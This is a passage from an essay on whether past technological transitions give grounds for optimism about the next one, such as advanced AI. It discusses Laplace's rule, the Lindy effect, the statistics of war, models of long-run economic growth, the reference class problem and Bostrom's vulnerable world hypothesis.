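For transitions, the optimist would need some comparable reason to think that societies cannot fail. Without one, it is hard to justify putting half the prior on "always". If "always" gets a prior of 1%, three successes raise it only to about 4%, and the chance that the next transition succeeds is 81%, close to Laplace's 80%. The jump from 80% to 96% comes from the prior, since the three successes are the same in both calculations.

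### Counting years instead

Any forecast that counts transitions depends on how one divides up history. Measuring how long a society has lasted seems to avoid this problem. The relevant quantity is then the hazard rate, the chance of failure per unit of time, given survival so far. If the hazard rate is constant and known, past survival doesn't change the forecast. A radioactive atom that has existed for a thousand years is as likely to decay tomorrow as a new one of the same kind. Likewise, a society with a known 1% risk of collapse every year still has a 1% risk next year, even if it has already survived for two centuries.

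Past survival is informative when the failure rate is unknown. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) analyses a hazard rate that is constant but equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some maximum. High rates usually cause early failure, so each year of survival is evidence against them, and the estimated hazard falls, approaching 1/t per year after t years. Something that has lasted a century then has about an even chance of lasting another, and about a one in three chance of reaching three hundred years.

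This pattern, in which older things have longer expected futures, is the Lindy effect. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after a story about comedians' careers and the deli where people discussed them. Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, connects it with antifragility, the ability to become stronger under stress, but Ord shows that the effect doesn't require this. An atom of an unknown isotope stays the same while its observer grows more confident that the isotope is stable. The estimated lifetime can lengthen even for something that is wearing out.

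A long record of survival is weak evidence that societies have learned to handle crises. Industrial societies may have lasted because they got better at handling them or because the risk was low from the beginning, and their age alone is consistent with both explanations.

Ord also identifies conditions under which the effect stops. One is a minimum hazard. If the risk can never fall below, say, one in a thousand per year, further survival eventually stops improving the outlook. Another is a hazard that grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in human old age, which is why a person of ninety should not expect another ninety years. Someone who thinks the dangers of technology are growing exponentially therefore has no reason to find a long history reassuring.

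An estimate based on counting years also depends on when the count starts. Farming societies have existed for about 12,000 years, and Ord's formula would give them a 99% chance of lasting another century. For industrial society, which is about 250 years old, the chance is 71%. The world has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years without an all-out nuclear war, which gives a 44% chance of another century without one. The start date makes as much difference as the choice between three transitions and twenty-four. Starting even earlier, at the origin of our species, is useful mainly for estimating the risk of extinction from natural causes.

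The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached similar estimates with a different argument. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and assumed that the date of his visit was not special. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that he was visiting during the middle half of the wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, the wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be one third as long. Gott therefore predicted that the wall would last between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit.

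Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that observers should expect their position to be typical unless they have evidence that it is special. At 95% confidence, the method predicts that something's remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Gott applied it to humanity and estimated that the species would last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total.

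The method has done well in tests. Gott made predictions for the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays that were running on the day the paper appeared. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all within the predicted ranges. For the 313 world leaders in power that day, Gott reports in *Space Longevity* a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided, which is close to the expected 95%.

A prediction method can achieve its stated success rate and still be of little use. Ord illustrates this with human lifespans. Suppose that every year someone predicts that each living person will live as long again as they already have. Half the predictions will be too low and half too high, but they will absurdly give a five-year-old five more years and a ninety-year-old ninety more. A table of life expectancies would give far better predictions. For industrial society, Gott's 95% range runs from about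 six more years to almost ten thousand, which is too wide to help anyone plan.

The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, concluded that Gott's proposal contains "a grain of truth" but lacks the universal predictive power Gott claimed for it. One problem is that the proposal assumes the observer arrives at a random time. A theatre critic who goes only to opening nights sees every play when it is one day old, and would be wrong to expect most of them to close within the week. Similarly, people tend to ask whether society will survive a transition when one seems to be starting, which is not a random time.

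### How long must a peace last?

War is a real test case for how long a good run must be to show that a risk has changed. Since 1945, no two major powers have fought a war on the scale of the world wars, and historians call this period the long peace. The long peace might mean that large wars have become less likely, or it might be luck.

Clauset tested these explanations against each other in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and presented the work again, with further discussion, in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with each war measured by its battle deaths. On average, a new war began every 1.91 years. Clauset classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were nineteen large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only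 five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

To see whether chance could explain the drop, Clauset simulated many histories in which the underlying risk never changed. Each simulation kept the real starting dates of the wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. About 11% contained clustering as severe as that of 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

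Large wars are rare and their sizes vary enormously, so long quiet stretches are common even when the risk is constant. Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. Even if no large war had followed 2003, the required time would have been only a few decades shorter.

This does not show that the risk stayed the same. The rate of large wars after 1940 was about half the earlier rate. Even if that halving was real and permanent, confirming it from the record of wars alone would take another century. Clauset acknowledges that the small number of large wars makes changes hard to detect, and concludes only that any change since 1945 was not dramatic.

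The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. The Mershon Center's *An End to War* reports that he counted an average of two systemic wars per century over the past five hundred years, or about a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of seventy years without one is about 24%. That chance falls below 5% only after roughly 150 years without a systemic war.

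People have mistaken a quiet period for a trend before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, quotes an earlier writer who thought his country's nearly forty years of peace were unparalleled, even though a new war had already ended that peace by the time he wrote.

The psychologist Steven Pinker reads the record more optimistically, and argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of almost every kind has declined over the centuries. In a separate defence of the decline of war, he points out that many other forms of violence have fallen or disappeared. Early civilisations all practised human sacrifice, which has vanished, and homicide rates in Europe fell at least thirty-five-fold between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century. Pinker also proposes causes for the decline. Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think* cites his argument that international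 trade makes a major war less likely because peace has become more profitable.

Pinker and Clauset disagree partly about what to measure. Pinker is mainly concerned with each person's chance of dying in a war, so he divides deaths by population. Clauset uses total deaths, arguing that the world's population has grown so much that dividing by it almost always produces a decline. In an interview for Nautilus' *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, Clauset agreed that an individual's risk has fallen and said this was consistent with a stable rate of wars of each size. Pinker's measure is the natural one for judging how dangerous life is, but if the number of people killed in the largest wars has not changed, a fall in deaths relative to population cannot show that governments have become better at avoiding those wars.

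Other statisticians have questioned the choice of 1945 as the turning point. *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* (Røsjø, 2018) reports that Céline Cunen and Nils Lid Hjort searched the 51 largest wars for the date at which the pattern changed most clearly, and found it in 1965, with fewer deaths per war afterwards. Cunen said the evidence for that date was not conclusive. A search through many dates will also turn up some apparent break by chance, so it needs stronger evidence than a test of one date chosen beforehand.

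Assuming a constant risk also has problems. If the risk had been constant throughout history, Clauset's model suggests that a war with a billion battle deaths would probably have happened already. None has, and Clauset told Nautilus that the rules governing war must therefore have changed at some point before the past two centuries. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, even for individual pairs of states. With gaps of that kind, the chance that a new conflict begins soon falls as peace continues. This is the Lindy effect again, and it gives some support to Pinker.

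The war data are much better than any list of transitions. They cover 95 events with known dates and estimated deaths, and they include many failures, while a list of successful transitions includes none. Yet they are still not enough to determine whether the risk of a large war has halved. Pinker's case is therefore strongest where it relies on causes such as trade, because researchers can study causes without waiting for another century of peace. Clauset similarly told Nautilus that a model with information about where wars were fought, who fought them and why might need fewer years to detect a change.

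## Do past transitions show that another is coming?

The recurrence claim, that past transitions show another one will come, is easy to defend for small transitions. The fourteen most recent technologies on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list arrived on average about once every seventeen years. If they keep arriving at that rate, the chance of fifty years without another is about 5%. A change as large as farming or industry is much harder to forecast.

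Two such changes in twelve thousand years is an average of one every six thousand years, or less than a 2% chance per century. Researchers who think a large transition might come soon instead measure time by how often the economy doubles. By that measure, the last two centuries are about as long as the several thousand years before them.

### Hunting, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) gives the most explicit version of this argument. It models world product, the total value of everything people produce, over two million years.

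Nobody recorded world product for most of that time, so Hanson started from a series that the economist Brad De Long built from population estimates. Until a century or two ago most people lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people meant roughly twice as much production. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer estimates, based partly on genetics, of about ten thousand people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 data points.

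Hanson then described the series as a sequence of growth modes. Within a mode the economy grows exponentially, which means that it always takes the same time to double. To join an old mode to a new one, he used this formula:

world product = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the contributions of the old and new modes, and a controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. If a is 1, the total is their sum. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, a sharp switch, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For industry he estimates 0.094, a very gradual switch, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

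| Mode | Time for world product to double | Speed-up over the mode before | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times, compared with the growth of animal brains | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times | More than 590-fold |

The model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple curve of continuous acceleration, which reached infinity in 2004.

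To project the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, a transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson's projection was conditional on history being a series of exponential modes and on new transitions resembling old ones. In his May 2000 draft, he concluded that if both held, the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. He changed this to "could see" in the later version, which Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes. He wrote in that version's abstract that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

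### Two speed-ups and some animal brains

"Weakly" is a fair description. The model has eight adjustable numbers: a size and a growth rate for each of the three modes, and a value of a for each of the two transitions. Fifty-four data points may be enough to estimate these, but a forecast of the next transition depends on how much transitions differ from one another, and the series contains only two, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

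The third speed-up in the table comes from a different kind of evidence, the fossil record, which suggests that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years after animals became common. Hanson treated this as the growth mode before hunting, but acknowledged that brain size is not directly comparable with world product.

The forecast is much more precise with the brain data than without it. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula for predicting the next value from a small sample gives a 95% range for the next doubling time. With all three speed-ups, the range runs from about three and a half days to seven weeks. With only the two that come from world product, it runs from about an hour and a half to seven years, which includes no speed-up at all. Two or three numbers can easily agree by chance, so the closeness of Hanson's figures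 of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks is not strong evidence that the forecast is precise.

Dates are even less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson published. Comparing it with brain growth gives 2072. Hanson also counted doublings of each mode's own contribution alone, and got 2067, 2075 and 2120. The two ways of counting are about equally reasonable, but only the first gives dates that have already passed.

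Hanson tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. It then predicted that world product would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but world product actually grew 37-fold. The model's estimate of the industrial mode's doubling time was almost exactly right, but its predicted date for industry becoming dominant was forty years too late. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than timing.

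Hanson's formula implies that world product should have doubled in about thirteen years after 2000, but according to figures from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, it took nineteen. All three projections of the next mode start from a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the economy has not come close to growing that fast.

Whether to measure time in years or in doublings of the economy is still the most important assumption. Hanson counts doublings because a new way of growing may require an economy of a certain size, or because a larger economy makes more attempts to find one. Both ideas are plausible. But counting years gives less than a 2% chance of a large transition this century, while counting doublings suggests that one may be due, and two transitions are too few to show which measure is right. Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable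 best guess, though he sees no strong reason to expect any pattern in the timing of growth modes.

### One long acceleration

The same history can also be described without separate modes. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that a larger population has more ideas, that better ideas produce more food, and that more food supports a larger population. In his model, growth speeds up continuously as the population rises, and the farming and industrial revolutions are parts of a single curve.

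A short equation expresses this:

growth rate = s × (size of the economy)ᴮ

If B is 0, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250, 125 and so on. The total never exceeds 2,000 years, no matter how many doublings there are, so the economy becomes infinitely large by then. Any B above 0 also leads to infinite size in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

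David Roodman built the most careful model of this kind, and Open Philanthropy published his account of it in 2020. The model covers world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. For 10,000 BC, he assumed that 4 million people each produced $400 worth of goods per year. His estimate of B is about 0.55, which means each doubling of world product takes about 68% as long as the last.

Roodman also added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can change the later course of growth. When he ran the model repeatedly from 10,000 BC, growth exploded before 3000 BC in one run and had not exploded by AD 5000 in others. When he started it from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

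Roodman interprets the model's infinite output as a sign that some factor missing from the model will become important, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources to a related model, the simulated economy took off, used them up and collapsed. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could move sharply in either direction.

Roodman also tested how well his model predicted each data point from only the earlier ones. World product in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the paths the model projected from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, and the four since 1990 were surprisingly low. A good model's errors would be scattered at random rather than clustered by period. Roodman accepts that the nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, as Hanson's modes would predict, but slow recent growth fits neither his model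 nor Hanson's modes well.

### How many people lived in 5000 BC?

Ben Garfinkel argued that nobody has the data to choose between these descriptions. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he reported that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compared six datasets and described the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates both Kremer and De Long used, joked that they hadn't pulled numbers out of the sky, "Well, not often." Hanson himself, in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

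An example from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the matter with Garfinkel, shows how much the conclusion depends on these guesses. Suppose that the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, far more than anyone believes. Growth must therefore have sped up well before the industrial revolution. But suppose that the estimate for AD 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1500. The same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite possible, so it no longer provides evidence of a speed-up.

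Garfinkel fitted Kremer's type of equation to population data that stopped at 1700, so that the industrial revolution could not influence the result. The exponent came out between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes slowing, steady and accelerating growth. He gave this result little weight because the data were so bad. He was confident only that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, and saw almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

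Christiano agreed that the ancient figures were too noisy to use, but he still preferred continuous acceleration. He argued that a model with three separate modes has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that people take the three modes seriously mainly because historians talk about revolutions, and that this tradition is no more reliable than the population figures Garfinkel had rejected. If the data cannot distinguish between the models, people have to rely on their priors, and his favoured the simpler curve.

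Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to size, which means B equals 1. Any B above zero leads to a singularity, so rejecting 1 doesn't rule out a lower value such as 0.55. Roodman also complained that Garfinkel never specified how far, or in what pattern, the data could stray from a curve before the curve counted as wrong. Without such a rule, one could defend any curve by blaming every mismatch on noise. Garfinkel accepted both points.

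Roodman thought Hanson's paper also had the second fault, and a deeper one. Hanson's formula makes growth depend on the date. Taken literally, it implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago, too small to notice, and has doubled every 6.3 years since. A proper theory would explain how the state of the world at one time produces the changes that come next, and Roodman knew of no simple theory that produces growth in separate bursts.

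Garfinkel replied with evidence from outside the growth series. He leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth fell around the industrial revolution. Most prominent economic historians seem to agree with him. If population drove invention, it is hard to explain why the breakthrough came in Britain rather than China, which was about as advanced and had roughly thirty times as many people. Barriers can hold growth back for a long time, as when bad institutions kept North Korea's growth far below South Korea's. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited how much anyone could produce.

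This is a good explanation of the industrial revolution, but it makes the next transition harder to predict. If growth sped up because people stopped depending on plants for energy, another jump would require removing another barrier of similar importance, and the removal of the first does not show that a second exists. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay suggested that the supply of transformative inventions may be finite, with most of them already made. On that view, the industrial revolution was a single burst and growth will eventually fade.

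Garfinkel still did not reject the recurrence claim. He wrote that if the growth rate has jumped twice in human history, a forecaster using only that fact should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, depending on the prior. That estimate sets no time limit, so it would be consistent with a jump in ten thousand years. Christiano summarised his reading of the historical trend as "maybe, maybe not", which he considered an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

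### Friday 13 November 2026

Even with good data, extrapolation can fail. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The curve put the population at any date at roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. In 1960, with 67 years to go, that gave 2.7 billion, and the true figure was about 3 billion. With one year to go, it would give 180 billion.

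The curve matched the historical estimates to within about 7% on average. It also seemed to become more accurate as evidence accumulated. According to the paper, using population figures up to their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the final date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The doomsday projections held up for decades after publication. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up article titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that the projections began to falter only around 1993. The cause, slowing population growth, had begun about 25 years earlier. Growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Open Philanthropy, and has since fallen by half. Shendruk (2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*) notes that the birth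 rate is also about half what it was in 1960.

The date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The biologist Joel Cohen pointed out to Gibbs that the original estimate had a margin of five and a half years either way, and that von Foerster chose 13 November because it was his birthday. But even if the singularity were due in 2032, at the late end of that margin, the curve would put today's population at roughly 30 billion.

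The link between prosperity and births changed. For most of history, people who could produce more food raised more surviving children, and more children eventually meant more workers and more ideas. In the twentieth century, people in one country after another became richer and chose to have fewer children. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not allowed for that choice. It broke one step in the feedback loop, even though the population had not run out of food or space. Nineteen centuries of data contained no sign of this change because the step had held throughout them.

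Von Foerster probably would not have been surprised. When the paper appeared, *Time* reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, describes the forecast as tongue in cheek and says von Foerster expected some form of control to keep the population within bounds. His date applied only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years, and the paper was partly an argument for preventing that.

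The equation's close fit to the population data did not even settle the date of the singularity. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if one adjusts the equation's other numbers. Curves that rise towards infinity at different dates look much the same long before those dates.

Hanson and Roodman avoid part of this problem by using world product, which kept growing quickly after births fell. But their arguments still depend on whatever caused past acceleration continuing. Roodman's model predicted faster growth after 1990 than occurred, and the fall in births is one likely reason. If growth sped up because each generation had more people with ideas, it should stop speeding up when generations stop getting larger.

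### Workers that an economy can build

Artificial intelligence matters to this debate because it might restore the link between wealth and growth in the workforce. In Kremer's loop, a richer world produced more workers by raising more children. If software and machines could do most human work, a richer world could expand its workforce by building more of them, whatever happened to the birth rate.

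Tom Davidson's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), examines this possibility. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Two of his arguments come from economic models. In standard growth models, extra machines add less and less to output when there are too few people to operate them. If machines can replace those people, that limit disappears. More capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital, and most of the models predict explosive growth.

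Davidson's report also contains what he calls an ignorance argument, which relies much more directly on history. Growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons that economists do not fully understand, so it would be overconfident to rule out another speed-up. This is close to Christiano's "maybe, maybe not". The argument supports taking the possibility seriously but gives little idea of how probable it is.

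Critics of these forecasts also focus on the models. *The limits to explosive growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the results depend on a single number, α, which measures how output responds to more capital once machines can do all the work. If α is even slightly above 1, growth accelerates towards infinity, and if slightly below 1, growth slows. According to the essay, the explosive forecasts by Davidson, and by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, follow trivially from this property.

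Roodman's equation has the same form. If people invest a fixed share of output in new capital, the growth rate of capital is proportional to capital raised to the power α − 1, so α − 1 plays the same role as B. Each doubling of capital raises the growth rate by about 7% if α is 1.1 and lowers it by about 7% if α is 0.9. A small difference in α, which would be hard to measure, therefore determines whether growth explodes or slows down.

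If Kremer was right about the past, history offers some evidence that such feedback can be strong enough to accelerate growth. But the new feedback would depend on computers, electricity and research rather than on people, land and food. Economists can study present-day industries to learn how much each additional unit of research or computing contributes, and a better estimate of the population in 5000 BC would hardly affect the answer.

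Karnofsky draws a similar conclusion in Cold Takes. If better data showed that growth had not accelerated continuously, he would consider the case for explosive growth somewhat weaker, but the theoretical argument would remain. He uses the historical record mainly to answer people who say that growth has been steady for generations, so any forecast of a sharp change needs extraordinary proof. Either Hanson's or Roodman's account would support his answer, because in both the steady growth of the last century or so is a short and unusual part of the record.

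## Is the next transition like the earlier ones?

Past successes help forecast the next transition only if it is the same kind of case as the earlier ones. The rule of succession assumes this, because it treats all cases, past and future, as exchangeable.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed the idea in the 1930s, called a series of cases exchangeable if a forecaster considers every order of the same successes and failures equally probable, whatever the length of the series. If exactly one of three transitions fails, for example, the failure must be equally likely to come first, second or third. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series exchangeable must forecast as if every case shared one unknown success rate. This rate is the hidden number in the game that produces Laplace's rule. If the cases are not exchangeable, there may be no single rate to estimate,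 and the number of past successes is no longer enough to forecast the next case.

If someone regards transitions as exchangeable, learning the order in which they happened should not change their forecast. Suppose that one of six past transitions had ended in disaster. Most people would worry more if it was the latest than if it was the first, because recent technologies are more powerful and spread faster. Anyone who reacts this way does not regard transitions as exchangeable.

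Whether risk is constant or rising can make a large difference to the forecast for the next transition. Suppose the first of six transitions had a 1% risk of failure and the risk doubled each time, to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. The chance that all six would succeed is about 49%. A constant risk of 11.2% per transition gives about the same chance, so six successes are not evidence for either hypothesis over the other. Yet the risk that the seventh transition fails is 11.2% if the risk is constant and 64% if it keeps doubling.

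Doubt about whether the next transition resembles the earlier ones also limits how much a longer record can raise a forecast. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 50% chance that the next transition is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and a 50% chance that it succeeds if it is not. After six successes, Laplace's rule gives an 87.5% chance of success for a transition of the same kind, so the overall forecast is the average of 87.5% and 50%, or about 69%. After twenty-four successes, it is 73%. Even a million successes could not raise it above 75%, so this forecaster would learn more from one good reason to think the next transition is similar than from more successes.

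### The farmer's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken that expects food from the man who feeds it every day, until one day he wrings its neck. If he had fed it for a hundred days, the chance of another meal under the rule of succession would have been 99%, higher than on any earlier morning.

The days looked alike to the chicken, but the farmer was feeding it because he meant to eat it, and each meal brought the killing closer by making it heavier. A society could be in a similar position if the growing power over nature that makes it rich also gives it the means to destroy itself. A long period of getting richer would then be little reason to think it was safe.

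David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what could justify any inference from past to future. Such an inference assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic cannot prove this, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from past experience to the future already relies on that assumption.

A more practical difficulty in Russell's example is that the future always resembles the past in some respect. If the farmer had killed every earlier chicken at the same weight, this killing fitted a pattern too. The chicken could have avoided its mistake by learning what had happened to the others, or by finding out why the farmer was feeding it. People can likewise forecast a transition from similar cases or from its causes.

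### A sick Englishman in Madeira

Choosing the class is harder than it sounds. The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that staying in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite advice about whether he should go.

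Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new one. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects other theories of probability too, not only the theory that probabilities are frequencies, which some had blamed for it. Someone who treats probability as a reasonable degree of belief still has to decide which facts about John Smith the belief should depend on.

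For a country that imports its AI, the arrival of AI belongs to at least three classes of change. The table shows how often the people who lived through each class of change were better off, along with the estimate from Laplace's rule, which for a mixed record is (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2).

| Class | Cases | Successes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, as ITIF counts them | 6 | 6 by ITIF's judgement, 4 without early coal-powered industry and computing | 87.5% or 62.5% |
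| Changes in how most people make a living | 2 | 0 or 1 | 25% or 50% |
| Technologies that outsiders brought and controlled: farming in Britain, ocean-going ships in the Americas | 2 | 0 for the people already there | 25% |

The forecasts run from 25% to 87.5%, although they all use the same formula and the same history. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But the narrowest class that contains this transition has no other members, and the next narrowest have only two or three.

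Hájek answers that a transition has no single probability of success, only a probability of success given that it is of a certain kind. On this view the figures in the table do not contradict one another, because each is conditional on a different kind of transition. Hájek acknowledges that this does not solve the practical problem, since John Smith still has to decide whether to board the ship.

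### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that no general rule could make such choices. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compared inferring that all bismuth melts at 271°C because some samples do with inferring that all wax melts at 91°C because some samples do. The two inferences have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is any good. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. According to Norton, whether an induction is justified depends on facts like these about its subject.

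If Norton is right, the number of cases matters less than it seemed. One or two samples may be enough to generalize about bismuth, but a thousand candles would be a poor guide to beeswax. Even two or three past transitions could support a confident forecast if people knew some fact that makes transitions turn out alike.

Past transitions may have gone well because they were slow enough for people to adjust, because workers who lost their jobs could do other work that machines couldn't, or because mistakes stayed local, so other societies could learn from them. Researchers can test each explanation against history and then check whether it still applies. For example, if a transition happened everywhere within a few years, there would be no unaffected society left to learn from the mistakes.

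Critics object that Norton only moves the problem back a step. Chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform, so they relied on some further fact, which someone also had to establish. Norton replies that well-supported facts hold one another up, like the stones of an arch. Chemistry has thousands of such facts, but the study of transitions has very few, so a forecaster who follows Norton will often have to admit that nobody knows whether the licensing fact is true.

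### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both contributors to the blog Overcoming Bias, debated this choice in 2008. Hanson took the outside view, which forecasts from a class of past cases. His growth modes are one attempt to do this with past transitions. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, defended a form of the inside view, which forecasts from the causes at work in the case at hand.

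The outside view has a good record with ordinary projects. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days. They would have done better to ignore their plans and ask how long earlier students had taken.

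Hanson made his best argument in the post *Test Near, Apply Far*. He wrote that it is far too easy to invent new mechanisms and theories, so people have to test them where they have plenty of data before relying on them where they have little. Economists had tested their ideas about growth and innovation on many industries and countries, but nobody had tested the idea of a machine that rapidly redesigns itself to become more intelligent. A detailed causal story can seem convincing and still be wrong, as the thesis plans were.

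Yudkowsky agreed that the outside view works for theses, and explained why in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* and *The Weak Inside View*. Similar students write similar theses each year, so the same causes produce the new case and the old ones. Farming and industry changed what people knew and how they organised their work, but the brains that did the inventing stayed nearly the same. An AI able to improve its own design would change the inventor itself. No earlier transition did this, so averaging them could not show its effect. Yudkowsky claimed to know only the general direction of the change from this reasoning, not dates or growth rates.

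Hanson and Yudkowsky each found a real weakness in the other's position. Hanson asked for well-tested ideas, but his series of world product contained only two transitions, whereas a forecast about student theses can draw on many thousands of finished ones. The causes Yudkowsky proposed were plausible, but in 2008 there was no self-improving machine on which to measure how strong their effect would be.

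Forecasters can partly satisfy both by testing each part of a causal story separately. Someone who expects machines to speed up research can measure how much they speed it up now and which steps still need people. Such measurements were hardly possible in 2008 but are now routine.

### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) describes a more general way the next transition could differ from earlier ones. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies that do both good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but if somebody does, there will be no reliable way to un-invent it.

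Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual history of nuclear weapons. Real ones need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only states have managed it. He asks what would have happened if passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. Anyone with a grudge could then have destroyed a city. The physicists of the 1930s had no control over how hard the weapons would be to make, and they found out only by doing the research. By then it would have been too late to keep an easy method secret.

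If black balls are rare, a careless society is about as likely as a careful one to go a long time without drawing one, so a long run without one is little evidence of care. Bostrom attributes humanity's record so far to luck.

People have drawn from the urn far more often than there have been transitions, but even this longer record supports only limited optimism. Suppose that there have been ten thousand important inventions, none of them black. By the rule of succession, the chance that the next one is also safe is 99.99%, but the chance that the next ten thousand are all safe is only about 50%. Under this rule, any long safe record has about an even chance of continuing for as long again. Even that estimate assumes that future draws come from the same mixture as past ones. If science is now reaching parts of the urn that nobody could reach before, we can infer very little about what is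 there from inventions like the wheel and the water mill.

People who worry about AI sometimes say it could make existing dangers easier to create. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Gates's warning that only a few people with access to advanced AI might be needed to develop new pathogens. This is close to Bostrom's example, in which the weapon is dangerous because it requires so few people and resources.

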